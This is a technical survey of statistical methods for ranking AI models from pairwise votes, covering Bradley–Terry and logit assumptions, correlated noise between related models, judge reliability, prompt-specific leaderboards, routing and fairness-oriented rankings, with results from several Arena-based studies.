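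The order can also reverse if only some users remember and repeat their first answer. In the population where 34 percent prefer A, six independent votes per user put A ahead, but B would be ahead if 15 percent of people in each group stuck to their first answer. Leaving a few weeks between repeated votes might reduce the problem, but people's standards could change in the meantime.

A wrong value of β does less harm if it is wrong by the same factor for everyone. The harmonic estimates would all be too large or too small by that factor, and with enough repeats the order would stay the same. Differences in β between groups are more serious. In the same population, if β were only 3 percent lower among A's supporters, their estimated preference would shrink from 1 to 0.97, and B would rank first even with unlimited independent votes. Neither single votes nor repeats can reveal such a difference.

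For close contests, repeated voting replaces an assumption about the population with assumptions about memory and noise that are also hard to check. It should be more useful for finding large reversals, where a small error in β would not change the order.

### Distortion within groups

Some groups can do badly even under a bound on average utility for the whole population. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, consider a system that knows which groups a user belongs to, such as an age group or a profession, and can choose responses accordingly. For each group, they compare the average utility the system provides with that of the best single lottery for the group, where a lottery is a fixed set of probabilities for showing each response.

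The algorithm maintains a lottery for every group. Because groups can overlap, it gives each user a mixture of the lotteries for the groups they belong to. After each vote, it adjusts the lotteries and their weights in the mixture. With enough users and only one vote from each, the distortion in every group is at most K. This is the best possible worst-case guarantee, because group membership may be unrelated to what people want.

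The guarantee improves when the members of a group have similar tastes. Let r be the average utility that members would gain if each got their favourite response instead of a draw from the group's best lottery. With enough votes, the group's loss is at most (K − 1)r. At β = 5, a group with r = 0.05 loses at most 0.08. If its best lottery has an average utility of 0.8, its distortion is at most 1.11, below the general bound of 2.5. If everyone in the group has the same favourite and the system can show it every time, r is 0 and there is no loss.

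Brodkey and colleagues also measured losses on real ratings, which, unlike votes, show strength of preference. They took 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees and simulated one vote per person. Each vote went to the coffee the person had rated higher, so K was infinite and the theory gave no guarantee. Across six overlapping groups, the distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.28 for a maximal lottery for everyone, 1.12 for serving the four coffees at random, and 1.08 for the group-based method. The lottery for everyone raised average utility in the whole population but lowered it in several groups.

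With noisier votes (β = 4), the lottery for everyone had a worst-group distortion of 1.27, compared with a theoretical limit of 2.07 for the whole population. These results suggest that actual losses can be much smaller than the bounds. However, every lottery in the experiment, including those used for comparison, had to stay fairly close to an even split, which limits how large the losses can be. The researchers also chose the groups partly by looking at a sample of the ratings, and did not test a ranking by average win rate.

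In a second experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 personas. Worst-group distortion averaged 1.36 for the lottery for everyone and 1.07 for the group-based method. The coffee study is better evidence about human tastes because the ratings in this experiment came from an AI model imitating people.

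## Pairs and judges that one score per model does not fit

The distortion bounds allow users' tastes to differ in any way, but they assume each user votes by the logit formula. In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu objected to this formula on grounds that apply even when one person makes all the choices. His example used two recordings of the same piece of music, and later writers replaced them with a red bus and a blue bus.

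### The red bus and the blue bus

Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and the other half take a red bus. A blue bus then starts running on the same route, with the same fare and timetable. Hardly anyone cares about the colour, so the two buses should split the existing bus passengers, with 50 percent of commuters still driving and 25 percent on each bus.

The logit formula gives a different answer. Cars and red buses were equally popular, and under independence of irrelevant alternatives their odds must stay at 1 to 1. The blue bus is as attractive as the red one, so each option gets a third of the commuters. The formula therefore predicts that a third of drivers will switch to the bus when a blue one is added.

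The objection applies to pairwise votes too. Suppose the blue bus costs slightly less than the red one, so against the car, the red bus gets 50 percent of choices and the blue bus gets 51. Adding log-odds then predicts that the blue bus beats the red bus 51 percent of the time, but nearly everyone would take the cheaper of two otherwise identical buses. The choice between car and bus depends on many things that vary between commuters, such as where they live and whether they like driving. These cancel out when both options are buses, leaving only the fare.

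### Correlated noise and nested logit

Thurstone's model can represent this cancelling if the noise in similar options is correlated. Let responses A and B have utilities a and b, and let each have normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the correlation between the two noises is ρ, the variance of their difference is 1 + 1 − 2ρ, or 2(1 − ρ). A wins when the difference in noise does not outweigh its lead in utility, so

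P(A beats B) = Φ((a − b) / √(2(1 − ρ)))

With a utility gap of 0.5, A wins 64 percent of the time if the noises are independent, 69 percent if their correlation is 0.5, and 87 percent if it is 0.9. The utilities are the same in all three cases, but the votes become more *decisive*, meaning that the odds of winning rise more steeply with the gap. Compared with a pair whose correlation is ρ₀, the slope is steeper by a factor of

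k = √((1 − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ))

No single set of scores can describe both pairs of related models and pairs of unrelated ones. Suppose A and B are two versions of one AI model, with utilities of 0.5 and 0 and a noise correlation of 0.5, and C is an unrelated model with a utility of −0.5. Then A beats B 69 percent of the time, B beats C 64 percent and A beats C 76 percent. Thurstone's model with independent noise, fitted to the first two results, would predict that A beats C 80 percent of the time.

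In the Bradley–Terry formula, the same correction multiplies the log-odds, so that the log-odds of A beating B are k(a − b). Economists reach this formula through the *nested logit*, which puts similar options into groups called nests. Each nest has a number λ between 0 and 1 that measures how different its members are. If the buses have utilities r and b, the nest as a whole has the strength

(exp(r/λ) + exp(b/λ))^λ

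and competes with the car's strength, exp(c), in the usual way. Those who choose a bus then pick the red one with probability exp(r/λ) / (exp(r/λ) + exp(b/λ)). If all three options have the same utility, the shares are as follows.

| λ for the buses | Car | Each bus | Decisiveness k between the buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 41% | 29% | 2 |
| 0.1 | 48% | 26% | 10 |

At λ = 1 this is the ordinary logit, and as λ approaches 0 the car's share approaches 50 percent, the sensible answer. When people choose between the two buses alone, only the second formula applies, with k = 1/λ. So λ determines both how decisively people choose between similar options and how much share those options take from each other when there are more options to choose from.

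### What pairwise votes cannot identify

Arena's pairwise votes do not contain enough information to estimate these correlations. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies the model with normal noise and any pattern of correlations. It proves that with three or more options, infinitely many combinations of utilities and correlations produce the same pairwise win rates.

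In the simplest case, all the options have the same average utility. Every pair then splits 50–50, whether the noises are independent or almost identical. But when all the options are offered together, the car could get anywhere from a third of the choices to nearly half.

Counting the unknowns suggests why the problem is general. After fixing the zero and unit of the utility scale, a model of n options with free correlations has n − 2 more unknowns than there are win rates. For Arena's 427 models, the excess would be 425, no matter how many votes each pair received. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also proved that choices among three options at a time are enough to identify all the utilities and correlations.

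Researchers who have only pairwise votes must therefore add assumptions. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) gave Arena's models correlated performances and divided each gap in utility by the standard deviation of the difference between the two performances. To limit the number of unknowns, they built the correlations from a few numbers per model. They noted that the votes still do not determine a unique set of correlations. For instance, adding the same random amount to every model's performance changes all the correlations without changing the difference between any two models. They therefore interpreted measures of how dissimilar two models are, which this ambiguity does not affect.

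### Votes between related models

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* takes a simpler approach. Before looking at any votes, the researchers labelled each pair as versions of one model (such as GPT-4 from March and June 2023), different sizes from one generation (such as Llama 3 8B and 70B), different generations from the same lab, or unrelated. Each kind of relation got one multiplier k, which was set to 1 for unrelated pairs and estimated together with the scores for the rest.

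The main data were 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. Dropping ties, and then pairs with fewer than 50 remaining votes, left 1.14 million votes on 2,650 pairs. Votes between versions of a model were 1.37 times as decisive as votes between unrelated models with the same gap in scores. The multiplier was 1.26 for different sizes of a model and 1.12 for models from the same lab. If unrelated models have independent noise, these multipliers correspond to correlations of about 0.47, 0.37 and 0.20 between the noise of the two models in a pair.

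A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55 percent to 57 percent, and one of 70 percent to 76 percent. For example, the larger Llama 3 won 64.7 percent of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller one, but their results against the same other opponents imply a win rate of only 60.3 percent.

That comparison needs no fitted multiplier, and the researchers repeated it for every pair with at least three shared opponents. For unrelated models, the direct log-odds rose almost one for one with the log-odds implied by shared opponents (slope 0.99). The slope was 1.28 for two versions of a model, 1.23 for two sizes of a model and 1.10 for other models from the same lab. So Bradley–Terry's rule for adding log-odds works well on average for unrelated models but fails for related ones.

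The treatment of ties affects the size of the result, particularly for versions.

| Votes | Ties | Versions | Sizes | Same lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | Dropped | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| 2023–24 | Davidson's model | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| 2023–24 | Half a win each | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| 2025 | Dropped | 1.24 | 1.15 | 1.17 |

Voters declared a tie in 44 percent of votes between versions of the same model and 35 percent of votes between unrelated models. Counting ties as half wins narrows the gaps most for the pairs that tie most, which hides part of the effect. Davidson's model can allow related models to tie more often and still have more one-sided results when they don't tie. All the multipliers stay above 1, but the value of 1.37 for versions clearly depends on leaving the ties out. It is also estimated from only 17 pairs, with a 95 percent interval of 1.20 to 1.76.

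The last row of the table comes from 135,634 votes on 53 newer models between April and July 2025. The three multipliers together differed from 1 by more than chance would explain (p = 0.004). The individual estimates were much less certain, because this dataset has a thirteenth as many votes as the main data. When the researchers required 50 decisive votes per pair, as in the main data, the interval for versions ran from 0.97 to 2.37. The newer votes therefore support the direction of the effect more than its exact size or its order by closeness.

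Timing does not seem to explain the effect. Arena often collects many votes between a new model and its predecessor just after launch, when the voters or their prompts may be unusual. But giving every model a separate score for each week left the multipliers almost unchanged, at 1.36, 1.23 and 1.13. Unrelated models that launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99. Giving models separate scores for 20 prompt topics did not remove the effect either.

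Similarity between the answers may explain more than model family does. In the 2025 data, pairs of models with more similar wording got more decisive votes, and family labels added almost nothing to the predictions once wording was included. In votes from summer 2024, similarity of formatting was the best single predictor of decisiveness, though family labels still helped. In both datasets, similarity of wording or formatting predicted decisiveness better than similarity of meaning. This fits the idea that shared features cancel and leave voters with a few clear differences.

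The cancelling could also happen across voters instead of within one person's judgement. If some people like the style of every Claude model and others dislike it, their disagreement adds variation to votes between Claude and GPT models but doesn't affect votes between two Claude models. Arena's data has too few votes per person to distinguish the two explanations.

### Small changes to the ranking, larger ones to sibling odds

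Adding the multipliers barely changes the leaderboard. On the 2023–24 votes, ratings moved by 2.2 points on average, and none moved by more than 8. No model changed rank by more than three places, and no two siblings swapped order. About 89 percent of votes were between unrelated models, so votes between related models have little influence on the scores.

The effect matters more to a lab that wants to know how often its new version beats the old one. On votes held back from the fit, ordinary Bradley–Terry scores put the log-odds between related models about 9 percent too close to zero, and the multipliers roughly halved the error. But multipliers learned from earlier votes overcorrected when applied unchanged to later models. Across the related pairs in two sets of newer models, the best single multiplier was about 1.1.

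Direct votes between the new version and the old one make a multiplier unnecessary. In simulations based on the fitted model, about 260 such votes were enough to estimate the win rate to within roughly 3 percentage points. When the new version met only unrelated opponents, the estimate from ordinary Bradley–Terry scores stayed about 2.5 points off, no matter how many votes the new version received.

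### Three answers at once

Since Arena never offers three responses, the researchers tested Debreu's original prediction with AI judges. Eight models answered 200 Arena prompts. Four judges, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-4.1 nano, together made 138,400 judgements, each time picking the best of two or three answers.

The test compared two menus. One contained a model, its sibling and an outsider, and the other replaced the sibling with an unrelated model of similar strength. Under the logit formula, the odds between the outsider and the first model should be the same on both menus. If the sibling takes votes mainly from the first model, the outsider should do better against the first model when the sibling is present.

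The outsider did better with all four judges. Its log-odds against the first model rose by an average of 0.10, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.16. For three equally good answers, this would give the outsider about 36 percent of the choices instead of 33. The effect is much smaller than in the bus example, where the car gets 50 percent.

Part of the bus effect may come from combining different prompts. Suppose two sibling models are both good at programming and poor at poetry. They split the wins on programming prompts, while the outsider wins the poetry prompts. Totals over all prompts would then show the bus effect even if the logit formula held exactly for every prompt. Comparing choices within the same prompt reduced the average shift to 0.03, which was no longer clearly above zero. Two judges still showed a shift of 0.12, and the other two showed none.

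The cause matters for understanding how judges choose, but less for forecasting how many users would pick each model from a list, because users also send a mixture of prompts. There is less evidence on how people choose from such lists. In the PRISM dataset, 1,396 people rated up to four answers on one screen. Ratings of related models were more correlated than ratings of unrelated ones, as correlated noise would imply, but choices clearly shifted for only one pair, Claude 2.0 and 2.1.

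### Copies and average win rates

Copies of a model can also change a leaderboard for reasons unrelated to how people compare similar answers. Suppose X beats Y 55 percent of the time, Y beats Z 68 percent, and X beats Z 60 percent, with all pairs equally common. A developer then adds a copy of Z that wins and loses exactly as Z does.

| Model | Average win rate before | Average win rate with a copy of Z |
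|---|---|---|
| X | (55 + 60) / 2 = 57.5% | (55 + 60 + 60) / 3 = 58.3% |
| Y | (45 + 68) / 2 = 56.5% | (45 + 68 + 68) / 3 = 60.3% |

Y overtakes X although no win rate between any two models has changed. Y beats Z more often than X does, and this advantage now counts twice. Bradley–Terry scores follow average win rates here, so the leader in the fitted scores changes too, with X going from 5 rating points ahead of Y to 11 points behind.

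If the win rates followed Bradley–Terry, X would have a win rate of 72 percent against Z instead of 60, and the copy could not change the order.

A company that made both Y and Z could exploit this by releasing another version of Z, even a weak one that nobody uses. The multipliers for related models would not prevent this, because they adjust votes between the two versions of Z, not votes comparing either version with X or Y. A leaderboard could instead divide one opponent's weight among near-identical models, although someone would have to decide which models are similar enough. Ranking by pairwise majority would also keep X first.

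### Limited attention

Similarity is one reason decisiveness varies between pairs. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) offers another reason, that some differences are harder to notice. A user may see at once that one answer is incoherent but miss a subtle mistake in a fluent one. The underlying theory, which economists call *rational inattention*, is that people decide how much effort to put into getting information by weighing that effort against the information's value.

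In Xing's version, the log-odds that A beats B are

η + β(a − b)

where a and b are the utilities that voters would assign after careful thought. The attention β can now differ for every pair. The default η covers anything that favours one response regardless of quality, such as appearing first.

A 50–50 split can then arise because two responses are equally good or because voters do not notice the difference. Bradley–Terry fits a small score gap in both cases. The number of votes needed to tell which response is better also grows with 1/β², so halving attention requires about four times as many votes.

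Uneven attention can put the wrong model first even when the majority is right about every pair. In an example from Xing, models A, B and C have true utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and there are no defaults. The log-odds are 0.4 for A over both B and C, and 2.0 for B over C. This could happen if C's answer contains an error that B's answer openly corrects, while A's answer gives the right facts without drawing attention to them.

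Model A wins 60 percent of its votes against each of its rivals, B and C. B wins 40 percent against A and 88 percent against C, so it averages 64 percent. The Bradley–Terry fit therefore puts B first, about 21 rating points ahead of A, if all pairs are equally common.

More votes would not reveal the mistake, because they still can't separate β from the utility gap, and the default adds another unknown. Xing proves that if defaults can take any value, every set of utilities is consistent with the same pairwise votes.

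### Cycles in Arena votes

If one score per model is enough, the log-odds around any loop of comparisons add up to zero. In the example, going from A to B to C and back to A gives 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0, so one score per model does not fit. This happens even though there is no majority cycle, since A beats both B and C.

Xing looked for such loops in the same 57,477 Arena votes that Huang and colleagues analysed. Dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. Xing then split the squared log-odds into a part that a set of scores can reproduce and a part that circulates around loops.

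The circulating part made up 4.2 percent of the total. Random variation alone would produce some circulation, so Xing generated 2,000 artificial datasets from the fitted Bradley–Terry scores. The circulating part averaged 2.5 percent in these datasets, and it was at least as large as in the real data in only 0.8 percent of them. This is good evidence against a single score per model, but the misfit is small. The best-fitting scores lose about 0.003 bits of information per vote, compared with the 1 bit in a fair coin toss.

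Counting ties as half wins weakens the result, raising the probability of so much circulation by chance from 0.8 to 6 percent. Including pairs with fewer votes makes the excess statistically insignificant. No single loop stands out either.

Xing acknowledges that limited attention is only one possible cause. The votes combine many people and prompts, and a mixture of user types can break the rule for adding log-odds even if everyone pays full attention. Correlated noise between related models can also break it.

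### Near-copies and hard comparisons

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* finds that votes between related models are more decisive than their scores imply. Similarity seems to predict this for near-copies, but limited attention seems to predict the opposite. If two answers are hard to tell apart, people might miss the better one, which would make β low.

This counts against the assumption that similar answers get less attention, but not against limited attention in general. Xing's formula allows any β for any pair, and similar answers may be easier to compare. A reader can go straight to the sentence where two nearly identical answers differ, but has to work out which parts correspond when the answers are organised differently. This explanation also fits the finding that answers of very different lengths get less decisive votes. The high tie rate between related models suggests that voters often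 see no important difference, but when they do see one, they mostly agree about which answer is better.

Measurements other than votes could help separate these explanations. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The true gap in closeness between the bars was known. A single choice contained almost no information about the size of this gap, but response time contained some. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. Arena could also record response times, although they would be harder to interpret when people have to read two long answers.

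### Reliability scores for judges

People in the bar experiment also differed from one another. For the most sensitive person, the log-odds rose about six times as steeply with the gap as for the least sensitive. AI judges differ as well, and each one can easily judge thousands of pairs, which is enough to estimate its own slope. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, give judge k a reliability γₖ:

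P(judge k prefers A to B) = σ(γₖ(a − b))

Suppose A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and two judges have reliabilities of 2 and 0.5.

| Pair | Judge with γ = 2 | Judge with γ = 0.5 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 88% | 62% | 75% |
| B against C | 88% | 62% | 75% |
| A against C | 98% | 73% | 86% |

The first judge's log-odds are four times the second's on every pair. Because this ratio is constant, the fit can estimate the judges' reliability without the correct answers. The combined votes do not follow Bradley–Terry, which would predict from the other two rows that A beats C 90 percent of the time.

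As with β, the votes determine only the product of reliability and score gap, so Xu and colleagues fix the scale by making the reliabilities multiply to 1. If all models had the same score, every judge would split every pair evenly and the votes would contain no information about reliability.

The fit now weights each vote by its judge's γ when it matches predicted wins to observed wins, so a surprising vote from a reliable judge moves the scores more than the same vote from a less reliable one.

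In simulations with judges of differing reliability, the 95 percent intervals from an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit contained the true scores less often as the number of votes grew, because the intervals shrank around the wrong values. The estimated order of the models is more likely to be right than the gaps between their scores, as long as all judges share one ranking and vote on every pair equally often. The order can be wrong if most of the votes on some pairs come from careless judges.

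On real judgements, the estimated reliabilities in one group of eight AI judges ranged from 0.046 to 3.511. When two models' scores differ by 1, the least reliable judge would choose the better model only 51 percent of the time.

Xu and colleagues also had ten AI judges compare responses from Chatbot Arena conversations. Accounting for reliability raised the rank correlation with human votes from 0.970 to 0.996 and moved GPT-4 from third place to first. However, GPT-4's lead was much smaller than the uncertainty, since its new score was 0.728 and the runner-up's was 0.725, with intervals extending about 0.2 on either side.

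Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, tested a similar model that replaces each judge's vote with its stated probability of preferring one text over the other. Eight small AI models judged summaries of news articles. Estimating each judge's reliability raised the average rank correlation with human ratings from 0.494 to 0.505. The gain is modest, but judges with higher estimated reliability agreed more with people and gave fewer non-transitive judgements.

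However, Qian and colleagues point out that if most judges consistently prefer long answers, no method can distinguish this shared bias from a correct majority without outside information. Both models also treat the judges' errors as independent. Three judges built from the same model would probably make many of the same mistakes, but the fit would count them as three separate opinions, much as a leaderboard counts copies of Z as separate opponents.

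Reliability weights are a poor choice when voters want different things. Suppose each person in the earlier population, with its two opposing camps of 60 and 40 percent, cast enough votes for their own reliability γ to be estimated. The best-fitting scores would follow the majority. Because γ cannot be negative, the fit would give everyone in the minority a reliability near zero and treat their consistent preferences as noise.

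## Rankings for particular users and prompts

Only 0.6 percent of Arena's prompts involve SQL, a language for querying databases, so a model that excels at SQL gains almost nothing from it in the overall ranking. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* that a stable SQL ranking would need 3,000 to 5,000 votes on SQL prompts, which means Arena would have to collect about a million votes in total. A ranking for something narrower, such as joining two SQL tables, would require even more votes in total.

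The researchers instead trained a language model that reads a prompt and outputs a Bradley–Terry score for every AI model on that prompt, so votes on one prompt also inform the scores for similar ones. If a(z) and b(z) are the scores of A and B on prompt z, then

P(A beats B on prompt z) = σ(a(z) − b(z))

Prompt-to-Leaderboard starts from small open language models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters and replaces the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs 130 scores, one for each ranked model. It then trains them by maximum likelihood on up to 1.5 million Arena votes. If the scores were the same for every prompt, this would be an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. Unlike a reward model, the method can rank all 130 models before any of them has answered the prompt.

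The best version predicted the results of 41,507 votes kept out of the training data better than the ordinary leaderboard did. Its advantage in log-likelihood was several times as large as the ordinary leaderboard's advantage over a coin toss. The predicted rankings differ widely between topics. For example, o1-mini does much better than GPT-4o on arithmetic and much worse on suspenseful horror stories.

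Another version gives the scores a meaningful zero by treating "both are bad" votes as votes for an outside option with a strength of 1, as in the earlier formula. On this scale, o1 and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini are about equally reliable at horror stories but not at arithmetic.

People who send the same prompt get the same ranking, even if they want different things from the answer. Because of those differences, the votes on a single prompt can still come from a mixed logit.

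### Combining the scores for many prompts

A company could use this method to rank models on its own customers' prompts. Frick and colleagues calculate each pair's win rate on each prompt, average the win rates over the prompts, and fit new Bradley–Terry scores to the averages. Averaging each model's scores over the prompts would be simpler, but it can give a different order. If prompts differed as the users in the earlier 20–80 population did, averaging the scores would put A first even though B would win most of the votes.

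Frick and colleagues prefer win rates because a higher average score does not mean that a model wins more often. But averaging the scores would be better for a company that wants the highest average utility, if people who send the same prompt agree and voters are equally careful on every prompt, though both conditions are doubtful.

The researchers tested the combined rankings on Chinese prompts and on math prompts. With 100 to 250 prompts, the combined ranking was nearly as close as possible to a ranking fitted directly to the category's votes, whereas a separate fit needs thousands of votes. The method saves fewer votes than this suggests, because the language model had already been trained on 1.5 million votes, including many in these two categories. The combined rankings could be much less accurate for topics that Arena's visitors rarely ask about.

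### The routing test

A *router* sends each prompt to whichever model has the highest predicted score. In January 2025, Frick and colleagues entered four routers on Arena as if they were ordinary models. The routers chose among 34 AI models and competed in 8,616 comparisons. The best router scored 1,389 and ranked first, 25 points ahead of the best single model, an experimental Gemini. A 25-point lead means winning about 54 percent of votes. When the researchers compared scores in each competitor's weakest category, the lead was 51 points, because the router could avoid models that were bad at a particular task.

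All four routers beat the Gemini model. If each had the same number of comparisons, each score had a margin of error of about 15 points. The best router's lead was therefore probably real, though picking the best of four would exaggerate it a little.

The benefit was much smaller on LiveBench, a test of 1,000 questions with verifiable answers. The largest router scored 59.3, compared with 59.2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best single model in a smaller pool. It is useful to match the best model without knowing in advance which one it is, but a router trained on votes learns which answers people prefer, and these are not always correct.

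Routers can also stay within a budget. Suppose one model costs 1 cent per answer and wins 40 percent of votes against typical opponents, while another costs 5 cents and wins 60 percent. With an average budget of 2 cents, the router should use the expensive model a quarter of the time, which gives a win rate of 45 percent. Frick and colleagues prove that if the votes on each prompt follow a Bradley–Terry model, maximizing the router's average win rate also maximizes its Bradley–Terry score.

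### Confidence sets for ranks on particular prompts

The scores for individual prompts come without margins of error. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, provide them for a simpler model, in which the scores depend on a prompt's tags, such as "code" or "creativity":

A's score = A's baseline + the sum of A's adjustments for the prompt's tags

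This is still logistic regression, with extra columns for the tags. With ten AI models and ten tags, the fit has 99 free parameters instead of 9.

To find the possible ranks, the researchers estimate the gap between each pair of models and put an interval around it. They then count the models that are clearly better or worse, as Arena does for its rank spread. Using the gaps gives narrower ranges than Arena's method, which compares the separate intervals for each score. If two scores have independent standard errors of 8 points, their 95 percent intervals overlap until the gap reaches 31 points. The gap has a standard error of 11 points, so a lead of 22 points is enough to separate the two models if they are the only pair being compared.

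A ranking involves comparing many pairs of systems, so some gaps will look clear by chance. To limit this, the researchers simulate the sampling errors many times and record the largest one in each simulation, measured in standard errors. They then make the intervals wide enough to cover this largest error in 95 percent of the simulations.

They applied the method to ten AI models in a public dataset of about 140,000 Arena votes. The table gives some of the estimated ranks for prompts with a single tag, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

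| Model | Code | Creativity | Problem solving | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 2 (1–4) | 3 (2–7) | 3 (1–8) | 3 (2–9) |
| Grok-4 | 5 (3–8) | 1 (1–2) | 9 (6–10) | 1 (1) |
| Qwen-Max | 1 (1–4) | 4 (2–9) | 2 (1–8) | 10 (6–10) |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 10 (9–10) | 10 (10) | 8 (1–10) | 8 (2–10) |

Grok-4 clearly ranks higher on specificity than on problem solving, but most differences are uncertain. Of the 100 rank intervals (ten models on each of ten tags), only two contain a single rank, and the average interval covers nearly seven of the ten ranks. Specificity is the only tag with a clear leader, and between two and eight models could be first on each of the others.

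Real prompts often have several tags, and combining them can make the differences clearer. For complex coding prompts with six tags, Qwen-Max ranks second, with an interval from first to third, and Grok-4 is clearly last. For creative prompts, Grok-4 is clearly first and Qwen-Max ranks ninth. These intervals assume that the adjustments for each tag add up, so they won't show whether a model that handles code and long explanations well separately does poorly when a prompt requires both.

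Avelar Menendez and colleagues also studied prompt length, using five older models and assuming that each model's score follows a straight line as length increases. One version of GPT-4 was clearly first on prompts shorter than 240 tokens (words or pieces of words). Beyond 1,127 tokens, the method could not tell any of the models apart, though they may still differ a lot. Uncertainty about each line's slope affects the estimated scores more as prompts get longer, so the intervals eventually become too wide to be useful.

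### Weighting people to match a population

The choice of population also matters when two groups disagree. Suppose 80 percent of a site's votes come from people under 35, who prefer A to B 60 percent of the time, and the rest come from older people, who prefer A only 35 percent of the time. A wins 55 percent of all votes and leads by 35 rating points. If under-35s make up only 40 percent of the population of interest, A's win rate there is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 35 = 45 percent, and B leads by 35 rating points.

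We can get this result from the site's votes by giving each older person's vote a weight of 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 and each younger person's a weight of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. Prolific, a company that recruits people for research studies, adjusts for demographics in its HUMAINE leaderboard, basing the target population on census data.

Reweighting makes the estimates less precise because a few votes get large weights. In this example, 1,000 weighted votes contain about as much information as 500 votes from a representative sample. The weights correct only for characteristics that the site records. If the older people who use the site are unusually keen on technology, tripling the weight of their votes will not make those votes representative of their age group.

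Census weights make sense for a ranking meant to represent the public. A company choosing an assistant for its staff should use weights that match its staff, and a ranking for current AI users would need weights that match those users.

### Local stability

Weights change how much each group counts, but the ranking still follows average win rates, so a large minority may like none of the systems near the top. In the first of Haghtalab and colleagues' two constructed populations, *f* is the favourite of 40 percent of people, but the Bradley–Terry order puts it last.

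Haghtalab and colleagues adapt a fairness standard from committee elections. A list's top k models are *locally stable* if no model outside them is preferred to all k of them by more than 1/k of users. The idea is that a group of a third of users should have a claim to one of the top three places. A ranking is locally stable if it passes this test for every k. In the first population, the Bradley–Terry ranking fails from k = 3 onwards.

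| Top of the list | Most users who may prefer an outside model | Users who prefer *f* to all of these |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 100% | 40% |
| *a*, *b* | 50% | 40% |
| *a*, *b*, *c* | 33% | 40% |
| *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | 25% | 40% |
| *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e* | 20% | 40% |

Moving *f* to second place would fix the problem, because each camp's favourite would then be in the top two. Local stability is only a minimum standard, though, because the new order would also pass the test in the second population. That population has the same win rates but more varied tastes, and everyone in it ranks *f* fourth, so second place would be wasted on it.

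### Choosing models for the users left over

The algorithm for choosing k models works in rounds and concentrates on the people whom its earlier choices do not suit.

1. It finds a lottery over sets of models. The sets in the first round have about k/2 models. If people compare an outside model with a randomly drawn set, about 2/k of them at most prefer the outside model to everything in the set.
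2. From the sets in the lottery, it picks the one that satisfies the most people. A person counts as satisfied if their favourite in the chosen set is at least as good as their favourite in a random set from the lottery at least a quarter of the time.
3. It sets the satisfied people aside and repeats the process for the others, with sets half as large.

Each round leaves at most about a quarter of the remaining users unsatisfied. At most a fraction 8/k of all users can be satisfied in the first round and still prefer a given outside model to every model in the chosen set. The second round has a quarter as many users and half as many places, so its limit is 4/k. The limit halves again in each later round, so the total is at most 16/k, plus a small allowance for sampling error.

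This guarantee is 16 times weaker than local stability. It guarantees nothing for a top ten, because the bound of 16/10 is more than 100 percent of users. To produce a full ranking, Haghtalab and colleagues run the algorithm for sets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more models and list the sets in that order, which raises the factor from 16 to 64.

The number of votes needed per user grows in proportion to k, apart from logarithmic factors. On a long list, this could be far fewer than a complete ranking needs, which for 427 models is more than 3,000 comparisons per person. But the number also grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, so even a top ten could require far more votes from each person than Arena usually gets. Arena would also have to choose each new pair based on the person's earlier votes, and the proof assumes that people never contradict themselves.

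### Simulated Arena users

Haghtalab and colleagues simulated users because the algorithm chooses its own comparisons and so could not be run on recorded Arena votes. They took the top 20 models from the dataset of 140,000 votes and fitted a separate Bradley–Terry ranking for each of the 20 largest prompt categories. Each category's share of the votes determined its share of the simulated users. Each user's ranking was a random variation on their category's ranking, with the amount of variation controlled by a parameter φ. At φ = 0.1 users mostly followed their category's ranking, and at φ = 0.9 their rankings varied widely.

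The ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking failed for the top four and top five at φ = 0.1, and for the top five at φ = 0.5. When a top five failed, more than a fifth of the simulated users preferred some other model to all five. The new method passed for every k and performed far better than its guarantee. A simpler version, which adds one model at a time for the users not yet satisfied, also passed for every k. It did slightly better than the new method, although it has no comparable guarantee.

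The simulation shows that Bradley–Terry could fail the test with differences like those between Arena's categories, but not that it serves real users badly. Real people send many kinds of prompt, and two people who both want help with code may disagree about the best model. Sampling error also makes the category rankings look more different than they are, and the wide intervals that Avelar Menendez and colleagues found in the same dataset suggest this could be a serious problem.

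### Portfolios of rankings

Local stability keeps a single list and reserves places on it for minorities. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) instead propose a small *portfolio* of separate rankings. They fitted 389 rankings using 89,193 decisive votes on 52 models from the same dataset. The rankings covered the whole population and groups of at least 50 votes that shared a language, a language family, a task or a combination of these.

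A ranking covers a vote if it gives the actual winner at least a chosen probability, such as 65 percent. A greedy algorithm first selects the ranking that covers the most votes, then repeatedly adds the one that covers the most remaining votes. Five rankings covered more than 96 percent of votes, compared with 21 percent for the global ranking at the same threshold.

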